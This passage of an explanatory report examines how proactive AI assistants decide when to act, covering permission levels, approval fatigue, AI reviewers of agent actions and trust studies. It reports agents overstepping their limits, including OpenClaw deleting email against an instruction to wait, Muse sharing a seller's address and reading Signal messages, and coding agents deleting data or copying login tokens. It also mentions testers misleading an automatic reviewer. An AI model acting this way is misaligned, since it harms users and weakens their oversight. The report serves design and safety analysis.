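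The government eventually admitted that it had no legal basis for debts it had calculated this way. In 2021 the Federal Court, approving a settlement, found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Refunds could not undo all the harm. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts.

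Averaging income gave the right answer for people with steady earnings and the wrong one for people whose earnings varied, and benefit claimants are especially likely to move in and out of work. The error was systematic, so a larger sample would not have cancelled it out. An assistant that estimates a user's income from three months of bank statements could make the same mistake, even if it is meant to help the user.

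### The child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, also pays child benefit. Parents who move abroad usually stop qualifying for it, but many don't tell HMRC they have moved. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them by comparing child benefit claims with Home Office passenger records.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC searched a random sample of 200,000 claimants for people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and removed the 12% of matches who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them to prove where they lived. It judged 61% of them ineligible.

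HMRC opened another 23,794 cases between August and October 2025, after changing the process. The experienced staff were not available in time, and managers thought the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area received an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

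The passenger records had known gaps, and the payroll check had caught some of the resulting errors. The records included cancelled trips. They covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through the Republic of Ireland and cross the land border without leaving a record.

HMRC's chief executive gave Parliament's Treasury Committee the latest results in September (Marks, 2026). Of about 23,700 closed cases, HMRC had found 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible. Its suspicion that people were ineligible was therefore correct in 39% of cases overall, but in Northern Ireland it was correct for only 82 of 826 people, or 10%.

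Some of the 9,300 may also have been eligible, because HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't reply. Not replying was evidence of ineligibility, since a parent who had moved to Spain might never see a letter sent to Leeds. But a parent overwhelmed by 70 questions might not reply either. The number of people counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, while HMRC was reconsidering some of its decisions.

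The reasoning behind the action threshold also suggests that HMRC should have asked people before suspending their payments. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, it gives them a month to reply first. By waiting that month, HMRC risks paying about £117, at 2026 rates, to an ineligible family with one child. If 39% of the families are ineligible, suspending payments at once is better only if it does less than about £75 of harm to each eligible family. If 61% are ineligible, as in the pilot, the limit is still only about £183. HMRC backdated the payments it had wrongly stopped, but in the meantime some families reported money trouble, distress and having to collect bank statements and medical records.

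The exercise did find thousands of incorrect payments, and HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million. The National Audit Office mainly criticises HMRC for making important changes between the pilot and the rollout without properly assessing the risks, not for using such data. The pilot's 61% applied to a process that included the payroll check, and HMRC no longer used that process. An agent's test results likewise apply only to the version and data sources that the company tested.

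HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payments, but this did not prevent the errors. A person who approves an inference without seeing any further evidence does little to make it more reliable.

HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, mainly because of phone calls. It handled 132 calls about the exercise in the week beginning 15 September and 2,798 in the week beginning 20 October. Complaints about child benefit as a whole had not gone up. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, but that total is a very poor measure of the harm the suspensions had done.

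### What carries over to well-meant help

Both governments were taking something away from people, and correct decisions mostly benefited public finances. An assistant that applies for a benefit or switches a supplier is meant to make its user better off. The user can also stop using it, which nobody can do with a tax authority. These are good reasons to expect less harm from an assistant's mistakes.

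But good intentions don't make an inference more accurate. In both cases officials used records for a purpose the records didn't suit, and the people affected had to prove the officials wrong. Assistants also draw conclusions from records kept for other purposes, such as receipts, calendars and bank statements. If an assistant cancels a subscription because the user hasn't opened the app for three months, but her daughter uses it on another device, the user has to notice the mistake, explain it and get the subscription restored.

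Well-meant mistakes may also take longer to discover. Thousands of people rang HMRC within weeks when their payments stopped, but people are unlikely to ring about money they receive, especially if they believe they are entitled to it. The National Audit Office notes that HMRC might hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so an incorrect payment could continue for years. C then grows every month, and an estimate that covers only the effort of withdrawing an application is far too low.

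Child benefit claimants may have to repay some or all of the money through the tax system if they or their partner earn more than £60,000, so some families choose not to claim. Suppose an assistant notices that a couple with one child has never received the benefit, applies for it and records a successful claim. One of the couple earns £90,000. At current rates the payments come to about £1,400 a year, so after three years the couple could face a bill of up to £4,200 for money they never asked for.

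Someone on a low income who has to repay a benefit has probably already spent it, and may have turned down other help or taken on a higher rent because of it. Marks says that HMRC considers recovering overpayments when it finds that a family was ineligible. The company could offer to cover any such debt, so the question of whether it would risk its own money applies here too.

### Ruth's threshold

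Ruth's assistant might be 90% sure that she wants food benefits. But applying for her helps only if she also qualifies, and Pennsylvania accepted only about three-quarters of applications in the outreach trial. If wanting benefits and qualifying are independent, the probability of both is about 68%. That is below the 80% required with the values used above, so the assistant should not apply without asking, even if she never answered its messages.

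The values themselves are doubtful. A mistaken approval might harm her much more than a quick rejection, which would disappoint her and take a little of her time. If the assistant has overlooked savings at another bank and she receives $100 a month for 18 months, the agency could ask for $1,800 back, which would be hard to repay from a small pension. The more likely an error is to go unnoticed, the higher the threshold should be.

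Ruth does read her messages, however, so the assistant doesn't need to settle these numbers. She is likely to reply, and a question would take her only a minute, so the assistant should apply without asking only if it is almost certain. It can also ask about the savings in the same message.

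## Setting permissions, notice and ways to undo

Designers cannot estimate the consequences and probabilities separately for every action an agent might take, so companies sort actions into classes beforehand. They decide which ones the agent may take without asking, which need the user's approval and which it may never take. They also decide how users find out what the agent has done and how much time users have to undo it.

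### What Dots, Muse and Duet may do alone

OpenAI lets Dots read without asking, and Keverenge reports that their background research uses read-only tools. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot sees that its user is working through dinner and suggests two meals with prices, but waits for approval before ordering. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) cites an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice by itself, and sent it once he approved.

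Users can change these boundaries. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which can block an action or require approval for it. It also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Some decisions, such as changing a password, stay with the user whatever the rules are. Purchases through Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, also need the user's approval, according to Ortiz.

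Read-only tools prevent unwanted changes, but they don't limit what an agent learns. Ruth's assistant worked out her income and rent just by reading. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites with the user's password manager, which could give them access to accounts the user never thought of connecting.

Meta has a second AI system, Sentinel, check the actions that its personal AI agent, Muse, proposes. Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta runs the two systems separately so that an action goes through Sentinel before it reaches the internet. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* lists sending an email and making a purchase as actions that need permission.

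Muse's permissions can be narrow. A user can let it read mail but not send any, or limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. For example, a user could presumably allow it to pay for one hotel before Friday and nothing else. Muse doesn't ask again before doing lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

Claude Duet, which Anthropic offers only on two of its paid plans, checks before it acts, so it stays at "suggest". Anthropic has given more detail about how Claude Tag, an agent in a team's group chat, chooses its response. Claude Tag can step in without anyone mentioning it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, the agent can reply, start deeper work in a separate thread, pass a message to work already under way, or say nothing. It should reply in the chat only when the answer is short, verifiable and new to the people there.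 This is a sensible test for interruptions, and it would suit a personal assistant too.

Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a much simpler rule, in which the agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Users can easily remember this rule, but it requires their approval for adding a dentist's appointment to their own calendar just as it does for emailing their employer. The agent will therefore ask often, and many of its questions will be trivial.

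The companies also differ on how long an approval lasts. Mistral's "always allow" applies to one function for one session. The same button in Grok Bot, an agent from xAI, can save a rule for later, as xAI's *Use Grok Bot* and its companion guide explain. A saved rule spares the user more questions, but it is a standing permission that the user may have granted hastily to dismiss a pop-up. Such permissions should expire unless the user renews them.

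### Written rules for the models

Developers also write rules for the model itself. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, requires a model working with a lot of independence to keep to a scope of autonomy that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or gaining access to data), when the model should stop and consult someone, and when its authority ends.

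Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. It compares this to how a financial adviser who spontaneously moves a client's money into bad investments is more to blame than one who does so at the client's request. The constitution also advises Claude to look for ways to avoid long waits for an answer, such as making its choices clear and reversible, but says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

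Suppose a user tells an agent, "Help me spend less this year", and the agent considers cancelling his gym membership. Under OpenAI's rule, the main question is whether the user's agreement with the agent covers cancelling contracts. Under Anthropic's rule, the agent must also recognise that it would be more to blame for a mistake because the user never asked it to cancel the membership.

OpenAI's approach is easier to audit, because a reviewer can look up what the user agreed to. But nobody can list every act in advance, and some agreements, such as "help me spend less", are very vague. Anthropic's higher standard still applies to acts the agreement doesn't cover, but Anthropic doesn't specify how much higher it is. The two rules are compatible, since an agent could use the agreed scope to decide what it may do and the higher standard to decide whether a permitted act is wise.

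Anthropic enforces a stricter rule than the constitution's in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that checks proposed actions and treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case adapted from the company's records, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", a task running on shared computers. The agent found the task with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had not authorised deleting that particular task, which could have belonged to a colleague. An assistant faces the same problem when a user with three subscriptions says "cancel my subscription".

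A proactive agent also reads a lot of text written by other people. Grok Bot's reviewer considers what users asked for in their own messages, but does not treat text from an email or a web page as their request. This rule is essential because if a message in Ruth's inbox reads "Please pay the attached invoice today", the request comes from the sender, and Ruth may not owe the money.

### Too few prompts and too many

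An agent that rarely asks permission has to judge for itself what it is allowed to do, and it can misjudge this while trying to help. Anthropic has recorded agents deleting stored versions of a program after misreading an instruction, copying an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster, and trying to alter a live database. The company calls this overeager behaviour, meaning the agent understood the goal but took more initiative than the user would approve.

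But when an agent asks about everything, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts when the company first described the automatic checks, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Techlicious expects the same problem with Muse, because people who use an agent to escape busywork will click through its questions. Meta's executives told Axios they were worried about this too.

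If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people aren't reading the requests. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each coding session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

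The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. They had less to lose than real users, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could be because testers who click quickly also get through more prompts.

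Too many prompts can also lead users to remove the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, who switched to a mode without enforced restrictions or wrote rules that allowed far too much. Anthropic found the same with Claude Code. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its text interface had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost anything a computer can do. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. If a company makes its agent ask about every small step, users may therefore turn off the prompts for large steps too.

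People do seem to read some requests, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They probably reject many of these plans because they want the work done differently, not because they have spotted a danger.

### Letting a second AI approve

OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI to answer most of the permission requests that their coding agents used to send to people. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted workspace and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but a separate agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and asked a person in three. At ten seconds per prompt, this would reduce the time the user spends answering from two hours to half a minute.

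These systems can also be better than people at spotting danger. In the experiment, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the human testers caught only six that it missed. Adding an ordinary human approval after the automatic check would therefore have interrupted people 1,053 times to raise the total from 937 to 943.

The automatic check did worse on 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from its own employees' sessions. It let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted something else as consent, such as an earlier approval of a similar action. An assistant could make this mistake with Ruth's twelve approved refund claims. Anthropic has since strengthened the system, and the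 share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% in tests using artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in the users or their work could explain part of the gap.

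In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps, although the results it had published covered only Claude Code. Some of those results should carry over to personal assistants. For example, a check that stops a coding agent from publishing a confidential report could also stop an assistant from posting a bank statement.

But an action can be safe and still unwanted. If Ruth's assistant books her a refundable hotel room for a funeral she doesn't plan to attend, the booking does no harm and may fall within its permissions. A second AI that reads the same inbox has no more evidence of whether she wants to go. Automatic review can replace prompts meant to catch dangerous actions, but not questions meant to find out what the user wants. Proactive agents need to ask more of these questions than coding agents do, because they act without a request.

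Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

### Asking questions that people will read

If automatic checks remove most of the routine prompts, the user can pay more attention to the rest. The figures on plans suggest that the agent should ask about a whole piece of work at once. Ruth's assistant could send one message on Monday morning listing the three things it would like to do that week, instead of eleven separate requests.

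Bundling carries its own risk, because users can miss a bad item among good ones. Ruth should be able to accept the dentist's appointment and refuse the new phone contract with one tap each. An action she can't undo should get its own message. xAI asks users to check the target, scope and values before they approve an action, and some of Grok Bot's requests carry a warning such as "This can't be undone". The assistant should put these details first. "Send your address to Mark T., whom you have never met?" is harder to approve without thinking than "Complete pickup arrangements?"

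A request should also expire. xAI lets a request from an open chat wait for an answer, but a request from work that started without the user expires after about ten minutes. Like the German rule on contracts made without authority, this treats silence as a refusal. It also prevents someone from approving a $40 ticket that has since gone up to $95. But ten minutes is short for an unexpected message, and anyone who is driving or asleep will miss it. It would be better to keep the request open until the facts change, for example when the price moves or the offer ends, and to check them again when the user says yes.

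A company can use Anthropic's method to test whether its users still read what they approve. It could occasionally send consenting users a request that anyone paying attention would refuse, make sure that approving it has no effect, and count the refusals. If only one person in seven refuses, the company shouldn't rely on approvals to justify anything serious.

### The OpenClaw deletions

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she confirmed. It began deleting messages anyway. Yue wrote on X that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

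She said the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait. This is her own diagnosis, but it is plausible because agents can lose details when they condense long conversations. Reports disagree about what she lost, and Axios wrote that the agent deleted files from her Mac.

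Yue had forbidden the deletions, but the agent was still able to carry them out. Her only protection was an instruction in the conversation, which disappeared with the rest of the text. Read-only access, which Dots use for background research, would have prevented the deletions without making the suggestions any worse. Once she had chosen which messages to remove, she could have given the agent permission to delete only those.

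Other safeguards would have limited the damage. The mail program could have moved the messages to a bin for 30 days, or paused after the first 20 deletions. A stop button on her phone would have helped too, if it cut off the agent's access directly instead of just sending it another message. OpenAI's activity view, which Ortiz describes, lets people stop or redirect a dot's background work from the ChatGPT app. The failure appeared only when the inbox was large, which also shows how little a small trial can reveal.

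### A seller's address

In autumn 2026, Muse arranged a pickup for an item on Facebook Marketplace and shared the seller's address. Whoever collects the item needs the address, so by the test from agency law, permission to arrange a pickup might seem to include permission to share it.

Arranging a sale and telling a stranger where someone lives are separate acts with very different consequences. If the seller had said, "Have them collect it from my house on Saturday", the agent would have a good case for sharing the address with the buyer. If the seller had only asked it to find a buyer and agree a time, the case would be much weaker, since the two could have met in a supermarket car park. A buyer cannot give their own agent permission to pass the seller's address to anyone else.

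Approval rules based on the type of tool can easily miss harmful disclosures. An agent arranging a sale may ask before every email and purchase but still share the seller's home address in a chat message, which can do more harm than most emails. A separate permission for disclosing personal details, whatever the channel, would help. The agent could finish the other arrangements and then ask, "Shall I give the buyer your home address, or suggest somewhere public?" It could also withhold the address until an hour before the pickup, so that buyers who drop out before then never learn it.

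### Messages on an encrypted app

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Muse had read messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, through permissions it held on the user's device. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but not from software on the phone that has permission to see what the owner sees.

Whether the user consented depends on how specific consent has to be. The user granted the permission and could have refused it, but people often grant such permissions for a particular purpose, like reading delivery notifications, and they can't tell from a general request for device access that it includes their private conversations. Someone who uses Signal has probably chosen it so that fewer parties can read their messages, and the people they message haven't agreed to the agent's access at all.

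Read-only access would not have helped here, because the problem was the reading itself. A check on outgoing actions would not have helped either, at least until the agent tried to use what it had read. The permission screen should name the apps it covers and exclude private messaging apps until the user adds them one by one. The activity log should also list what the agent has read, since a log of its actions alone would show nothing wrong in a case like this.

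### Notice that arrives and undo that works

A log is a weak form of notice because the user has to go and look at it. Muse keeps a record of what it has done and what it plans to do, which helps users who already suspect something is wrong. Everyone else needs a message, especially under "act unless stopped", where the user has to see the message in time to stop the action.

Suppose one user opens her assistant on five days out of seven, and another on two. If each day is independent of the others, a three-day notice period gives the first user a 2% chance of missing the notice and the second a 36% chance. For the second user, a week reduces the chance to 9% and two weeks to about 1%. A fixed period therefore gives the least protection to people who rarely use the agent. In reality the days aren't independent, because people go on holiday or into hospital, so even two weeks can be too short.

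The agent can usually tell whether the user has opened a message, so it does not need to rely on averages. The notice period could begin only when she opens the notice. If she never does, the agent should try another way to reach her or leave the matter alone.

The time allowed for undoing an act should start when the user learns of it and end before the act becomes permanent. If a shop accepts returns for 14 days and the assistant reports its purchases once a month, the user may learn of a purchase too late to return it.

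An undo feature has to restore the earlier position, and many don't. Meta lets users review and revoke Muse's permissions, as Techlicious notes, but revoking a permission only prevents future acts. xAI warns that an approval controls the proposed action and does not reverse work already completed. An assistant that wrongly cancels a gym membership may be able to sign the user up again, but perhaps at this year's price and with a joining fee. Before a company classifies an action as reversible, it should perform and reverse the action on a test account and record how much money and time both steps take.

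Disclosures are the hardest actions to reverse. Once an assistant has given a buyer someone's address or an agency someone's income, it can't take the information back. Actions that involve other people are almost as hard to reverse, because those people may already have changed their plans. If the assistant tells Ruth's sister that Ruth will visit on Sunday, a correction ten minutes later may be harmless, but by Saturday night the sister may already have bought food for the visit. Money is often easier to recover, for example through a refund, so companies may be wrong to reserve their strictest rules for payments.

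The table below applies this reasoning to common actions. The periods are judgements, and a company should adjust them once it knows how quickly its users read notices and catch mistakes. "Act unless stopped" and "act and report" assume the user has given standing permission for that type of action. Without it, the agent should only suggest the action. When an action fits more than one row, the strictest row applies. For example, Ruth's application for food benefits costs her nothing, but it discloses her income and possibly her nephew's, so her assistant needs her specific approval before sending it.

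| Action | Level of action | Notice | Time to undo | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading connected accounts and drafting | Prepare | A log of what the agent read | User can delete drafts at any time | Changes nothing, but the agent should read only what the user knowingly connected |
| Sorting mail or adding the user's own appointments | Act and report | Daily summary | 30 days | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, and constant questions would teach the user to click yes |
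| Deleting or overwriting files | Suggest | A list of the items before deletion | 30 days in a bin | The user may not notice a loss for weeks |
| Moving money between the user's own accounts | Act unless stopped | Three days from when the user opens the notice | 30 days, at no charge | The money is recoverable, but a missing balance can cause a bill to fail |
| Small refundable purchases under a limit the user has set | Act and report | Same day | The seller's full return period | A refund limits the loss, and the limit stops small purchases from adding up |
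| Large or non-refundable purchases, loans and subscriptions | Suggest | Full price, renewal date and cancellation terms before approval | Any cancellation period the law or seller allows | Reversal may be expensive or impossible, and a subscription keeps charging |
| Cancelling a contract or service | Suggest | What the user will lose and what rejoining would cost | Until the cancellation takes effect | The old price or terms may not be available again |
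| Messages to other people | Suggest, unless the user has authorised routine replies | Recipient and full text before sending | A few minutes' delay before the message leaves | The recipient may act on the message at once |
| Sending personal details to a company, agency or stranger | Suggest | The recipient and each detail, separately from any other approval | None | Nobody can take the information back |
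| Committing another person or disclosing their details | Suggest, then ask that person | Both people, before the act | None | The user cannot consent for someone else |
| Passwords, security settings and the agent's own permissions | Prepare instructions for the user to carry out | An alert if anything changes | Immediate, from a separate device | An agent that can change these can remove every other safeguard |

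## Measuring what unasked action does to trust

Ruth lets her assistant read her mail and her bank account because she expects it to be useful and to do only what she has allowed. If it does something she dislikes, she may take that access away and lose its help with bills and appointments. The harm from an unwelcome act can therefore be much greater than the effort of undoing it. A company can account for this harm only if it has some way to measure trust.

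### Competence, limits and reliance

When Ruth says she trusts her assistant, she may mean that it does its work well, such as reading the dates on her bills correctly. This is trust in its competence. She may mean that it does only what she has allowed, which is trust that it keeps to its limits. Or she may mean that she depends on it and no longer checks the dates herself. This is reliance, which is a behavior rather than a belief.

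A person can have one of these without the others. A man may think his agent writes excellent emails but refuse to let it send any, because it once sent one without asking. A woman with poor eyesight may rely on an agent she doubts in every respect, because she cannot read her letters without it.

Oh and colleagues define trust as how confident users are in an agent and how willing they are to rely on it. They divide it into five parts: whether users can understand and predict the agent, how competent it seems, how consistent it is, whether they like it, and whether they expect it to cope with new situations. None of these is specifically about whether the agent respects limits, although an agent that ignores limits will presumably seem less predictable.

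They also suggest inferring trust from the level of action people permit. Suppose a programmer lets an agent edit her tests without approval and then, after several errors, starts to review every edit. Her trust has probably fallen, even if she never says so.

### What one mistake did to trust

Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to judge agents in written scenarios. In one, someone taking a language class lets an agent book 15-minute review sessions but tells it to always get confirmation first. On day 2 the agent asks, gets a yes and books a session. On day 4 it books another without asking and reports this afterwards. The slot is free and the booking is correct.

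Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent switched away from the user's preferred level of action, and rose by 1.27 when an agent went back to it. When the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness.

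This incomplete recovery may be a reasonable judgment rather than a grudge, since an agent that has followed an instruction two times out of three is less dependable than one that has followed it every time. As one participant put it, "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior". When one good action followed another, trust rose by an average of 0.17 points. At that rate, it would take about six more good actions to regain the missing point. This is a rough guess, because agents that always behaved well were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

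The participants also chose between pairs of agents. When both did equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's preferred level of action 88.3% of the time. In other pairs, that agent made a small mistake, such as leaving out one translation, while the other did perfect work at the wrong level. If the user wanted to approve the action, participants still chose the agent that asked 68.3% of the time. But if the user had told the agent to go ahead alone, they chose the agent that did so only 15.0% of the time, and otherwise chose the one that asked unnecessarily. People seem to mind an unauthorised act much more than an unnecessary question, at least when the mistake is as minor as a missing translation.

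Repeated needless questions can still damage trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent that twice asked for approval after the user had told it not to.

The study has serious limits. Twenty-four of the 30 participants were students, all of them used language models at least four days a week, and they read about a simulated week in less than an hour. Nobody's own calendar or money was involved. A real user might be angrier, or might forgive an agent that had been helpful for months.

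The agents in these scenarios also broke explicit instructions. In the language class, the user had stated the rule on day 1 and repeated it on day 3. The study is therefore better evidence about how disobedience affects trust than about how a wrong guess does. Most proactive agents act on matters their users have never mentioned, and Ruth has not told her assistant to leave food benefits alone. She might lose less trust than the participants did because her assistant broke no rule, or more because an application to a government agency matters more than a review session.

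### When help feels like criticism

An agent can stay within its limits and still put people off, because an offer of help can imply that they need it. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that it came unasked. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. The workers then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

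People found help from both ChatGPT and a colleague more threatening when they hadn't asked for it. The average threat score rose from 2.37 to 2.70 for ChatGPT and from 1.83 to 2.83 for the colleague. The increase for ChatGPT was small compared with how much individual answers varied. It was smaller than the colleague's partly because people found ChatGPT more threatening than a colleague even when they had asked for help.

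In a second experiment, with 571 workers, an AI add-on either offered to work on some ideas and waited for an answer, or said it had "taken the liberty" of drafting the presentation. Workers found both more threatening than requested help, with scores of 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, compared with 2.47 for requested help. The difference between the offer and the draft was too small to distinguish from chance.

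This result is compatible with the finding that people care a great deal whether an agent asks. The add-on's draft changed nothing and the worker could ignore it, so both versions stayed at the "suggest" level. The experiment shows that asking permission does not stop an offer from stinging, but not that people would be equally relaxed about an agent that sent the presentation to the client without asking.

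Other research suggests when help from an agent is most threatening. In *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) found that unrequested help was more threatening when the task mattered to a person's identity. In *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) tested 199 software developers and found a threat only when the assistant was more competent than the developer. If that is right, better agents could make the problem worse, because they will outperform their users at more tasks.

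Research on human colleagues is often cited for the same point, but it measured the helpers' experience. *The Benefits of Receiving Gratitude for Helpers* found that people were more likely to be thanked for help a colleague had requested than for help they had volunteered. Michigan State University (2018) described part of the research as a survey of 54 employees over 10 days. Russell Johnson, one of the researchers, said that people who receive unrequested help begin to doubt their own competence, but the survey did not ask about the recipients' side, which he planned to study next. Based on the gratitude result, a company that counts thank-you messages should still expect fewer of them for unprompted actions, even when the help is good.

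None of these experiments tested people claiming benefits or paying household bills, tasks that may matter less to their sense of competence than their work does. But a 70-year-old might take reminders about every bill as a hint that she is becoming forgetful. Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose how much initiative an agent takes in each kind of task, and making its offers easy to postpone. Ruth could then have reminders about appointments but not about bills.

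### Five days with a proactive coding assistant

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when an agent interrupts their own work, which imagined scenarios cannot show. Fifteen professional programmers used a proactive assistant for at least five working days. It offered to improve their code when they gave the AI a vague instruction, rejected an edit it had proposed, or committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). It changed code only if the programmer agreed.

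| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Programmer opened the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
| After a vague instruction | 35 | 46% |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% |

The programmers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one said they felt "like advertisement". A person who has just turned down an AI's work probably doesn't want more of it straight away. Timing also mattered in Oh and colleagues' scenarios, where only 26.7% of responses accepted correct work that competed with something the user was doing, while 97.8% accepted work done overnight, even though it needed correcting in the morning.

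People may open a suggestion without trusting it. After five days, 66% of the programmers said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Many evidently found it useful without trusting its competence. That is reasonable if they could check the code themselves, but Ruth would find a benefits form much harder to check.

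The programmers also spent less time on suggestions the assistant volunteered (45 seconds on average) than on those they requested (101 seconds). Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the volunteered suggestions fitted the programmers' work. But those suggestions may have been simpler, or the programmers may have read them less carefully.

People opened suggestions at a steady rate all week, but the number of computers actively using the feature fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. A company that tracked only the opening rate would have missed this drop. Some of the people who became inactive may just have had no suitable work, and 8 of the 18 users continued after the required period. JetBrains, which makes the programming software, recruited the participants from its own research panel, and all of them already used AI regularly, so other people might have been less patient.

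### Official help that looks like a scam

People may distrust unexpected help even when it is genuine. In 2020 the US government sent nearly four million people their pandemic stimulus payments on prepaid debit cards, which recipients had no way to request. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2020) warned that the cards came in plain envelopes from "Money Network Cardholder Services" and that some people had thrown them away by mistake. Fox 7 Austin's *Check your mail* quotes a man who nearly threw away about $2,400. He opened the envelope, found a bank card and thought it was "a really clever scam".

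By 11 June, the bank that issued the cards had received as many as 35,000 requests for replacements, according to Fox Business' *Junk mail?*. This is less than 1% of the cards, and some of the requests were probably for cards lost in other ways. But anyone who threw a card away without realising what it was had no reason to request another. The government later put the Treasury's seal on the envelope, as AARP's *Don’t Toss Out Your Stimulus Payment With the Junk Mail* explains.

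A seal probably makes people trust a letter more, though a fraudster can copy a formal letter too. *The formality effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to act on formal government letters than on informal ones, and saw the sender as more competent and trustworthy. *A Comment on "The formality effect"* (Arispe and Marino Fages) reproduced the main results, with some differences between groups.

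Outreach can work even when some people are suspicious of it. In the California trials of messages about pandemic payments, every dollar the government spent on texts, emails and automated calls delivered between $50 and $8,000 in benefits, according to Harvard Kennedy School. But an average return doesn't show how many people deleted the message because they thought it was a fraud.

A message reading "You may be owed $1,400" could come from a helpful agent or a thief. The agent has one advantage over a government letter because it can put the message inside an app the user already knows. The message should name the agency and explain how to check the claim on the agency's own website, without asking for a bank number. Otherwise the agent may teach people to respond to later surprise offers of money, some of which will be fraudulent.

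Designers also can't easily guess how much claimants will trust a system. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide on benefits. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust even when the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. An assistant that helps someone apply is different from an AI that decides the claim, but a company should still ask claimants directly how much they trust it.

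### Why ten million downloads do not show trust

Meta's AI agent Muse seems to be evidence that overreach does little harm. Paul (2026) reported in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times since September, and that about a quarter of those who set up an account used it each day. Over the same period, Meta's own employees wrote more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour, including messages about private matters they had never raised with Muse. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents".

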